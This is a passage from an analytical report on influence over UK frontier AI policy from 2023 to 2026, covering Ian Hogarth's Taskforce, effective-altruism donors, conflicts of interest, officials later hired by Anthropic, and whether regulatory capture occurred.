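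Sunak had changed the emphasis by 12 June, when he described the same £100 million as funding for AI safety. This was six days before the government named Hogarth as chair and about ten days before Hogarth seems to have started work.

Hogarth may have had some influence before then. Governments usually choose appointees well before announcing them, and he and DSIT had to agree which investments he would sell, so he could have discussed the Taskforce's purpose with No 10 in early June or even in May. But nobody has published evidence of such a conversation, and Hogarth credited Sunak. In the UK government's June announcement, he said the prime minister had "laid out a bold vision" for AI safety. In September he called the Taskforce's work a mission "given to us by the Prime Minister". New appointees tend to be polite about whoever appointed them, but his account fits the dates.

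It is not clear who chose Ian Hogarth to chair the AI taskforce. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) had the caption "Sunak appoints AI taskforce chair", but "Sunak" may only have been shorthand for the government. The official announcement did not describe the selection. Since the chair would report to Sunak and the technology secretary, one or both presumably approved the choice.

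Clifford may have recommended him. TIME reported that Clifford helped design the Taskforce that spring. Clifford was sympathetic to safety researchers, but he was also an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies, so a recommendation from him would not be clear evidence of influence by either group.

Whoever chose Hogarth had probably read his essay, or at least heard about it, so his appointment looks more like a result of Sunak's interest in safety than the cause of it. The essay may have contributed to that interest, but so may Demis Hassabis, whom New Statesman (2026) suggests as an influence. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat. The magazine does not give the exact date, but the briefing could have been Sunak's meeting with DeepMind on 24 April.

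Hogarth had much more influence over what the Taskforce became. He hired the researchers, brought in the partners and made testing its main work. A different chair, perhaps from a bank or a software company, could have put most of the effort into public services. Sunak helped by letting Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, become the Taskforce's director.

Still, Hogarth told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI tools that made cyberattacks easier or helped someone design a dangerous pathogen, so its policy did not simply follow his essay. These were also natural concerns for the intelligence agencies, and three of the advisory board's seven members were national security officials. Safety advocates and security officials could agree to test for the same AI abilities even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

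The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows him still making his larger argument on 12 September, when he told peers that companies trying to build superintelligent AI had attracted $20 million of investment a decade earlier and now had $20 billion. When asked whether large language models were overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped.

### Claims of influence

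Organisations that try to change policy have a reason to exaggerate their success, because donors want results. Even so, CLTR's memo was fairly restrained. In the parts that POLITICO reported, CLTR claimed access through a presentation, a planned secondment and informal advice, but it did not claim to have changed a particular ministerial decision. Whittlestone's later presence at Bletchley makes it easier to believe that CLTR had good contacts.

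A policy that matches a group's recommendation may have come from somewhere else. In April, ministers announced that the Taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. *A New National Purpose*, published later by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended that the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, so the institute was at most asking ministers to drop the technology secretary. The recommendation therefore doesn't explain why Hogarth's terms in June had him reporting to the prime minister.

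The institute also wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, an outside advisory group. By September the council was gone, and a former member told the Lords committee about his time there "when it existed". This time the outcome matched the recommendation, but that alone doesn't show that ministers acted because of it.

### Better lobbying or a changed world?

The government denied that EA had shaped its AI policy. A spokesperson told POLITICO that the strategy was also about making sure society benefited from the technology, and that ministers had heard a broad range of views on the white paper. Another spokesperson said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

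These denials addressed a fairly narrow accusation. Ministers could reject the movement's philosophy, or know nothing about it, and still accept a researcher's argument that someone outside the companies should test their models. The government did not dispute that it was hiring safety researchers, whose names it had just published. But a researcher's EA connections are not evidence that the government took his advice.

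Haydn Belfield, an academic at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who identifies as an effective altruist, said think tanks like his had been petitioning the government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear risk. Ministers were now more receptive, but he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and said, "I just think the world's gotten worse."

Belfield had no obvious reason to play down his own side's achievements, and his point is hard to dismiss. If the advocates had been making much the same case for years, that case alone cannot explain why the government changed direction in spring 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November and GPT-4 in March, so ministers could now try for themselves the kind of system academics had predicted.

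But ministers in other countries could try ChatGPT too, and Britain was the first to set up a state body of this kind, so part of the explanation must be specific to Britain. It may be Sunak's ambitions, DeepMind's presence in London, or the advocates' earlier work. By 2023 Britain had GovAI in Oxford, CSER in Cambridge, and CLTR, which was founded by former civil servants and knew how to get a paper to the prime minister's advisers. When ministers suddenly wanted advice on extreme risks from people outside the companies, these groups were already there to give it, though they may not have become any better at lobbying.

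## How far did the companies and the safety advocates overlap?

The frontier companies and the safety advocates shared donors, employees and friends. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round and was also CLTR's main funder. Researchers moved between the companies and the nonprofits, and some later worked for the government.

Some of these ties matter much more than others. A person has a conflict of interest if they could personally gain or lose from a decision they are helping to make, for example because they own shares in a company it affects. Someone who once worked for that company, or knows its founders, is only acquainted with it. That may influence their judgement, but they do not lose money if the company does badly.

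### Donors with money on both sides

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, described the money as a grant, though POLITICO later called it a start-up loan. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy no financial stake in it.

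Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI gave it a seat on the company's board. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, took the seat and planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to achieve more than the money.

It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his organisation was funding his housemates' employer. No British official was involved, but the Amodeis founded Anthropic in 2021.

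Moskovitz and Tallinn did own part of a frontier company, Anthropic. The company announced that Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor who was later convicted of fraud, led the next round, which raised $580 million.

Tallinn's tie to DeepMind was smaller and older. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, which Google bought in 2014, so he presumably had no stake left by 2023. He also backed OpenAI early on and donated to two research groups concerned with superintelligence, one in Oxford and one in Berkeley, according to Fortune (2020). He co-founded CSER in Cambridge, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave it money.

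CLTR, which presented the July paper on frontier regulation to Sunak's advisers, relied on donations from Tallinn, who held shares in Anthropic, a company that the paper proposed to regulate. Its staff could have worried about losing his support if they made recommendations that hurt Anthropic. But Tallinn does not seem to have wanted Anthropic protected, since he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for the pause. CLTR described itself as independent and non-partisan.

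Tallinn said he had invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was dangerous and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He now thinks the plan failed. He complained of people who were worried in private but publicly tried to avoid any steps to deal with the problem.

### Hogarth's shares in Anthropic

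Hogarth had a documented conflict of interest. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, lists his investments in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera as directly within the Taskforce's scope. His Anthropic shares might have lost value if the Taskforce had warned the public about one of the company's models. Conjecture worked on AI safety and Lakera on AI security, so those two holdings could instead have biased him towards more government spending on safety.

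He agreed to strict terms on his investments. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 price, however long the sale took, so he could not profit from any rise in their value after he became chair. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in the British firm Faculty, which DSIT considered outside the Taskforce's scope. He remained a partner in the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies in AISI's field.

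Outsiders could not check these terms at first. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee that questioned Hogarth, asked DSIT how it was handling his conflicts of interest. Sarah Munby, the department's top official, replied on 19 October, two weeks before the summit. In her letter, published by UK Parliament, she wrote that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was too commercially sensitive to release. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, although the government had said in June that the measures would apply from the start of his role. He may therefore still have owned some of the shares that autumn, but the fixed price would have removed most of the temptation to favour those companies.

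DSIT's register also lists his first day as chair as 12 June, six days before the public announcement, and elsewhere dates the appointment to 14 June. If 12 June is right, he became chair on the day of Sunak's London Tech Week speech, which makes it more likely that he had already discussed the Taskforce's purpose with No 10.

### Researchers who changed sides, or worked for both

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI and later became head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. In September 2023 he was still chair of GovAI's advisory board. This was a conflict of interest, because a frontier company was paying him while he advised a nonprofit that proposed ways to regulate that company. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles needed care. But an advisory board does not necessarily decide what researchers publish, and GovAI's researchers did argue for binding rules.

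Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she worked for the British government. She has since been the prime minister's AI adviser and is now vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the institute. Her old job gives her useful knowledge of a company that AISI tests. It could also give her a conflict of interest, but that depends largely on whether she kept any financial interest in OpenAI, which AISI's short account of her career does not cover.

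Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and left the company in 2021. Byline Times reported that DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. He had a more obvious interest in ARC, the nonprofit he had founded, because its project ARC Evals became a Taskforce partner as he joined the Taskforce's advisory board. If he advised the Taskforce to use outside testers, ARC might benefit. ARC Evals also needed AI companies' permission to test their unreleased models, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

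### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Three people close to the 2023 policy later took jobs at Anthropic. One was Liam Booth-Smith, who had been Sunak's chief of staff at No 10. He left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, was the watchdog that advised former ministers and senior officials on outside jobs. It warned in its letter on the appointment that people might think he could offer Anthropic unfair access to government. In October 2026, he told MPs that rules for AI companies should be mandatory.

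Sunak himself became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job set these conditions for two years from the day he left office:

- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his government contacts to help it, or start any contact with the government on its behalf.
- He could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts connected with the government.
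- He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions ended in July 2026, nine months after ACOBA published its advice. A ban on using privileged information from his time in office had no time limit, and a separate ban on paid lobbying applies as long as he is an MP.

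ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward for his decisions as prime minister. He had met the company only in a group, and it approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. He also said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity that he and his wife had set up. This reduces his personal interest, but Anthropic still benefits from hiring him. ACOBA noted that he had introduced policies that could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reported that ACOBA was also worried about his access and influence at Microsoft.

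The third was Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit. In September 2026, he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that a government department had reviewed the two roles and approved safeguards.

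Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford to work for Anthropic while chairing ARIA. She was right, because the chair of ARIA can see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, as Tom Darling, a campaigner for tighter rules, pointed out in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. He said he did not want his new role to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

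These jobs are poor evidence about 2023. Anthropic was only two years old that spring, and nobody has shown that any of the three men expected to work there. The jobs could still affect how officials behave now, because anyone testing Anthropic's models can see that the company hires people from government. Darling wants a legal cooling-off period before policymakers can join companies they made policy about.

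### The Citizens' investigation

In October 2023, The Citizens claimed that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". The campaigners had found real connections, but most involved people who merely knew each other.

Their most striking claim was that DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the investment firm that Clifford had co-founded, in 2017 and again in 2022. Tech.eu's *A who's who of founders-turned-investors pump $158 million into London's Entrepreneur First* (2022) confirms the second investment, naming both men among the investors, along with the founders of Stripe, LinkedIn and other technology companies.

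This gave Hassabis and Suleyman a stake in Clifford's firm but gave Clifford no stake in DeepMind, so he would not have profited if the government had treated DeepMind gently. He might still have wanted to please his investors, even though he was on sabbatical from the firm. He should have declared the tie, though it was weaker than owning shares in DeepMind.

Clifford had other interests that The Citizens did not mention. The DSIT register *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* shows that he owned shares in Faculty and agreed to try to sell them under the terms of a government job he began in January 2025. He probably owned them while organising the summit, which Faculty had publicly endorsed. He had also invested in Plural, Hogarth's firm, and a member of his family was a GovAI researcher who had been on secondment to DSIT. The register sets out detailed conditions for his 2025 job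 but none for his work on the summit.

The table covers The Citizens' other main claims.

| Claim | Conflict of interest or acquaintance? |
|---|---|
| Christiano used to work at OpenAI | Acquaintance, unless he kept a financial interest |
| Google gave $10 million between 2016 and 2022 to Mila, the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded | A possible conflict, because Mila might want more money from Google; no personal gain shown |
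| Bengio advised ServiceNow, a software company that sells to the British government | A possible conflict over government purchases, but not over testing frontier models |
| EA funders supported David Krueger | A possible conflict if he advised on work involving those funders; otherwise a sign of shared concerns |
| Clifford chaired ARIA, which was the idea of Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings | Acquaintance at most |

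The Citizens also misreported the companies' June pledge, writing that they would "get" early or priority access to models when they had promised to give it. More surprisingly, the findings omitted Hogarth's shares in Anthropic, a stronger example of a conflict of interest than anything in the table.

### Did the advocates serve the companies or change them?

Andrea Miotti, then head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, told POLITICO in September 2023 that the "strong intermingling" of EAs with AI developers had left that part of the movement "very subservient to the AI companies". On this view, respected safety researchers made the companies look responsible, and in return the companies gave them jobs and access. Hogarth had invested in Conjecture, so Miotti was not entirely detached himself, but he later founded ControlAI, which has campaigned for much stricter rules than the companies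 want.

Open Philanthropy disagreed. Its spokesman, Michael Levine, said that people inspired by EA had been warning about AI since before the current laboratories existed, and that many of the organisations it funded were supporting strong regulation over industry's objections. If he was right, the advocates had taken their concerns into the companies and stayed independent.

Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2017 grant supports part of each argument. It hoped that working with a leading laboratory would make research on AI risk more respectable, so it expected to benefit from OpenAI's prestige as well as add to it. It also hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It is hard to know how well this worked, but Open Philanthropy's board seat did not stop OpenAI from setting up a profit-making arm in 2019, while the grant was still being paid, or from taking billions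 of dollars from Microsoft over the following years.

Miotti's word "subservient" is too strong for the British think tanks. GovAI and CLTR researchers publicly argued that self-regulation was not enough, and a group that took orders from the companies would have had little reason to do that. But they did not join the call for a pause, the demand the companies would have found hardest to accept. They may have thought a pause was unworkable or wanted to keep working with the companies.

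### A rule for classifying mixed cases

A practical way to classify someone with ties to both groups is to ask who was paying them at the time, what they personally stood to gain, and whether they had ever argued for something that would cost a frontier company money or limit its freedom. Pay and financial interests should count most. Someone on a company's payroll belongs with the companies even if they sincerely want strict rules, and someone who owns shares in one is a mixed case until they sell them.

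When a person's funding doesn't settle whether they were independent of the companies, their arguments can help. Calling for a pause, or for a power to block a release, is better evidence of independence than calling for "regulation" in general. Any judgement about independence also needs a date, because people change jobs. Clifford was working for the government in 2023 and for Anthropic in 2026.

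In April 2023, Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic but publicly called for a slowdown that could have reduced their value. From June he was an unpaid government official who could no longer profit from Anthropic's success. It is reasonable to count him from then on as an official with an advocate's views, with some caution about the months before he had sold all his shares.

Leung belonged with the companies while she worked for OpenAI, even though she co-wrote the July paper. Once she joined AISI, she was a government official. If she kept a financial interest in OpenAI, she should count as a mixed case until she gave it up.

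*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper, was written jointly by people paid by companies and people paid by nonprofits. Its arguments do not show which group shaped it more, because reporting duties and outside scrutiny would have burdened the companies, but licensing could have helped the largest of them by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

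## Did the companies capture UK policy?

The public evidence does not prove that the frontier companies captured British AI policy, that is, deliberately turned it away from the public interest and towards their own. The charge is still serious, because ministers relied on the companies for access to models, they left most rights groups out of the Bletchley summit, and a planned law that would have bound the companies came to nothing in 2025. But nobody has produced a record of the companies asking for these decisions.

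### What a charge of capture has to show

People often say that an industry has captured a policy when they mean only that the industry likes it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. On their definition, an industry captures regulation when it repeatedly directs the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

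- say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article founded the modern theory of capture, thought researchers could infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this method because almost any policy benefits somebody, and a company can gain through coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or because a good policy happens to suit it. They compare a weak accusation of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The argument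 would be a reason to question the son, but it would not be enough to convict him.

Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised an American railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while doing almost none, and that it would increasingly come to see things from the railways' side as it aged. A company might value a voluntary testing body like AISI for the same reasons. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected, not how the commission went on to behave.

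They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are currently much more common. They consider American airline regulation before the 1980s perhaps the closest to a proven case, but they have doubts about the evidence even there.

### Influence that needs no corruption

A company can influence policy without bribes or threats, because officials who don't understand a new technology have to ask someone who does, and that person often works for the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. The paper uses this argument to warn against hasty regulation, because the largest firms may end up shaping rules meant to protect the public. So people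 who want fewer rules can worry about capture as much as people who want more.

Prestige can have a similar effect. An official may adopt an executive's view of a problem because the executive is famous, or because only engineers seem qualified to have a view.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, showed experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks. Three were with people from civil society in the EU and one was with a policy expert at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

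| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and invite officials to dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power affect what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold awkward information and publicise favourable examples | 9 |
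| Status | Officials defer to people in the industry because of their expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence coverage through sponsorship, events and contacts | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. The British expert said companies could host workshops that influenced which harms policymakers considered most important. The expert also warned that a very technical discussion could turn a political question, in which many groups had a stake, into a matter for specialists.

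Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point, though many were worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic form of capture, in which large firms support strict rules to keep out competitors, and one of the three thought it irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

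The sample was small and not random, and the study covered the United States, so its results are most useful as a list of things to look for in Britain. Some are easy to find. Prestige was visible when Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London after the Bletchley summit. DSIT was also short of independent knowledge in spring 2023, when it employed only one frontier AI researcher and would have struggled to challenge what a developer told it.

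Consultations are a less likely route to capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals had sent to American federal agencies about AI. It found little sign that well-resourced companies gained an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material, as other scholars had warned they could. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups once the researchers allowed for comment length, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If Britain is similar, the companies' advantage probably came from private conversations and control of the models rather than from their replies to the white paper.

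In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) are more concerned about safety tests themselves. A company that runs tests looks responsible and becomes an authority on how to do them. It can then argue that the science is too young for firm rules, which steers regulators towards voluntary standards. Dario Amodei made this argument about a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, citing the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. The year before, OpenAI had called testing "nascent" and suggested that governments help the methods mature.

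Sunak's policy also put testing first and legislation later. He and the companies may simply have noticed the same problem, and the white paper had already put off legislation in March 2023. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. A test can protect the public and still help a company delay a law, so it is very hard to infer motives from the testing alone.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, has this difficulty too. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-six of the articles were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. One mechanism is a government repeating the industry's framing of an issue. A minister saying that regulation stifles innovation would be an example, but Conservative ministers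 would probably have believed that without any influence from AI companies.

It was also difficult to agree on which mechanisms each article showed. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive and cannot show whether these mechanisms changed policy. The study is a good guide to how companies try to get their way, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

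### The critics' best case

British critics made their strongest protest on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, when more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data coordinated the letter, and signers included Amnesty International and Mozilla. They said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most, and concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They were worried about employers letting algorithms dismiss people, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces using software to predict crime.

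Records of ministers' meetings support the campaigners' complaint about access. Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, had met far more companies than campaigners before the summit. He met Connected by Data only on the day the letter came out, when it was too late to change the agenda.

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, argued that this suited the companies because talk of frontier risk makes the developers indispensable. If the main danger is what the next model might do, its builders know most about that danger, and a government that wants to understand it has to work closely with them. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm is an expert on that harm, but has little to say about whether a future model could escape human control. When a government shifts its attention from existing harms like this to future models,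 it therefore changes whom it invites. Talk of frontier risk also advertises the companies' products, because it suggests they are very powerful.

This argument does not require the developers to be lying, because an executive can sincerely fear their company's technology and still benefit when ministers share that fear.

In February 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing", according to the Society for Computers & Law. The peers were concerned partly about competition. They feared that a few of the companies spending billions of pounds to dominate the market would gain control of an essential technology, as had already happened with other internet services. They also thought the government's view of safety had become too narrow and that fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated, although they did not rule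 out a catastrophe.

However, the peers also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which was more than Sunak's government was prepared to require. Their report supported both more attention to present harms and a form of strict rules for frontier models, which suggests that policymakers did not have to choose between the two.

Together, these critics can explain what happened without assuming a secret bargain. The companies gave the government access and expertise that nobody else had. Ministers came to see safety largely as a technical problem to solve with the companies' help, and people who saw it as a question of rights or market power had fewer chances to object.

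### What the critics' opponents can answer

The companies came under more scrutiny. The white paper had concentrated on the uses of AI and proposed nothing specific for developers of frontier models. Three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies had pushed for this kind of regulation, with rules for particular uses instead of for general-purpose systems. By November 2023, Britain had a public body whose main job was to look for dangers in those systems. A company that wanted only to avoid attention would have been better off under the white paper's approach.

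This is a strong reply to the claim that the shift towards frontier risk simply served industry, but a weaker defence of the arrangement that followed. By mid-2023 the companies could see that some government was going to examine their models. They might reasonably have preferred a friendly examiner with no power to stop a release, much as Richard Olney thought railroads benefited from a regulator whose supervision was almost entirely nominal.

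AISI has not behaved much like the commission Olney had in mind, though. It has published findings unflattering to the companies, such as the weak safeguards on a version of Claude. It has also made the government less dependent on company experts by hiring its own, which is close to what Wei and colleagues recommend as a protection against capture. But it still needs the companies' permission to see most models early, so it is less independent in getting access to models than in evaluating them.

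Concern about AI escaping human control is also older than the companies. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers founded CSER in Cambridge to study threats of this kind in 2012, after Google DeepMind began in 2010 but before OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

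So the companies did not invent the risk to gain influence over ministers, but they could still have used it for that purpose. The age of the idea doesn't show who persuaded Sunak to take it seriously, because an idea may circulate among academics for 50 years and reach a prime minister only when the head of a large company repeats it.

### The three-part test applied to Britain

The critics do not agree on what the public interest required. The open letter's signatories wanted protection from harms that were already happening, while the Lords committee also wanted more competition and more help for British AI firms. Safety advocates wanted outsiders to test dangerous models. Sunak thought the public would gain most if Britain avoided premature rules.

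A fairly modest statement is that someone independent of the developers should be able to examine the most capable models before release, and that the state should be able to act on the findings. It has some public support. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The statement meets the first part of the test because someone could reject it by showing that such a power would do more harm than good.

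The table applies the other two parts to the decisions that critics complain about most.

| Decision | Did policy move away from that public interest and towards the companies? | Is there evidence that the companies intended and caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating the summit on frontier risk, 2023 | No, because it brought more scrutiny of developers, although rights groups lost ground | They warned Sunak about extreme risks; no record shows them asking him to leave out present harms |
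| Making testing voluntary, 2023 | Not compared with March, when there was no testing; yes, compared with a law | They offered access; no record shows them making it a condition that there should be no law |
| Shelving Labour's narrow testing bill, 2025 | Yes | Anthropic met the technology secretary every month shortly before; nobody has published what it said about the bill |

The postponement of the bill comes closest to capture, because it left the companies free to refuse testing. One reported reason for the delay was worry about losing investment, but a minister can worry about that without any company threatening to withdraw it. If a company did make such a threat, or asked Kyle to drop the bill, the postponement would meet most of the test for capture.

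The companies' refusal to hand over model weights is better evidence of deliberate action. But officials decided they could manage without the weights, so it is hard to say the public lost much.

Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, so they would not call it capture if ministers absorbed the companies' view of AI by spending time with their executives and no executive ever tried to stop a law. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that industry influence lead to a policy against the public interest, and they count shared assumptions and prestige among the possible causes. The case that the companies captured UK policy is easier to make under that definition. It would still need evidence that ministers would have decided differently without the companies, and Conservative governments had preferred to avoid new AI laws since 2022.

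If capture did happen, it was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. AISI finds real dangers and tells developers about them. The parliamentary committees that criticised Britain's voluntary regime in 2026 wanted a law to support AISI's work, and none of them proposed closing the institute.

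Carpenter and Moss also accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture policy, including activists who value safety more highly than the public does. The open letter's signatories blamed the companies for the summit's narrow agenda. But several people who advised on it or worked for the Taskforce came from organisations that had studied extreme risks for years, and they had their own reasons for wanting ministers to concentrate on those risks.

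## How can the influence of the companies be told apart from that of the advocates?

Political scientists have three standard ways of measuring a group's influence on a policy. They can ask the people involved, compare the outcome with what the group wanted, or trace how the decision was made. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviewed all three methods and found serious weaknesses in each. For most of Britain's 2023 AI decisions, these methods cannot separate the companies' influence from the safety advocates'. They can settle the question for a few decisions and rule out some explanations of the others.

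Dür defines influence as a causal relation between what a group wants and what happens, and lists four channels for it. A group can lobby decision-makers, try to change public opinion, or help determine who the decision-makers are. Businesses can also have structural power, which means that ministers take their possible investment decisions into account even if nobody lobbies.

All four channels existed in Britain. The chief executives visited No 10, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, safety researchers took jobs in the Taskforce, and ministers wanted AI companies to invest. Structural power is the hardest of the four to see. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, quotes Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, as saying that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state"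 on innovation. He thought ministers should show some humility. A minister who thinks this way might drop a bill before any company asks him to.

### Asking the people involved

The simplest method is to ask lobbyists how much influence they or their rivals had, or to ask well-informed observers about everyone. Respondents can consider all four channels, including private conversations that left no record. But their answers measure what they believe about influence, or what they want others to believe.

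In Dür's example from European trade policy, nonprofits complained that they had little influence and business had a great deal, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to keep opponents from organising. Decision-makers often deny that anyone influenced them.

British witnesses had similar motives. CLTR needed to show donors that it had access, the government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy, and Hogarth credited the prime minister who had appointed him. Sunak's own account would be valuable, but he would naturally prefer to present the summit as his idea. He has also since worked for Anthropic and Microsoft, and his memories of 2023 may have changed along with his views. According to Fortune (2026), he told a room of chief executives that his work with "the two technology companies"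 had left him "even more convinced" of how much AI would change.

Accounts of the May meeting at No 10 differ. TIME reported that Sunak invited the three chief executives to a summit that Britain was planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit, which would give the companies a larger part in the decision. Both accounts may be true if the executives encouraged a plan that No 10 was already considering. Ritchie and his colleagues work for GovAI, one of the groups whose influence is in question, though it isn't obvious what GovAI would gain from crediting the companies. They did not attend the meeting and rely on a news report for this point.

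Outside experts make mistakes too. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* treated the summit as the prime minister's own gamble. It also listed an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the results, although the published text committed no company to submitting a particular model. Dür warns that experts may also repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. Experts surveyed about Britain would probably give the companies the most credit, and it would be hard to know whether they had evidence for this or had assumed it.

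### Comparing the outcome with what each group wanted

The second method, preference attainment, measures how close a decision came to each group's ideal result. It can detect influence that nobody saw, because successful lobbying should affect the outcome even when it is secret. Its major weakness is that an outcome can match a group's wishes for reasons other than its lobbying.

Even an official reference to a group's views is weak evidence that the group had influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 American federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Love argued that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. British ministers could likewise have cited the companies' support in February 2024 to defend a decision that the companies had not influenced.

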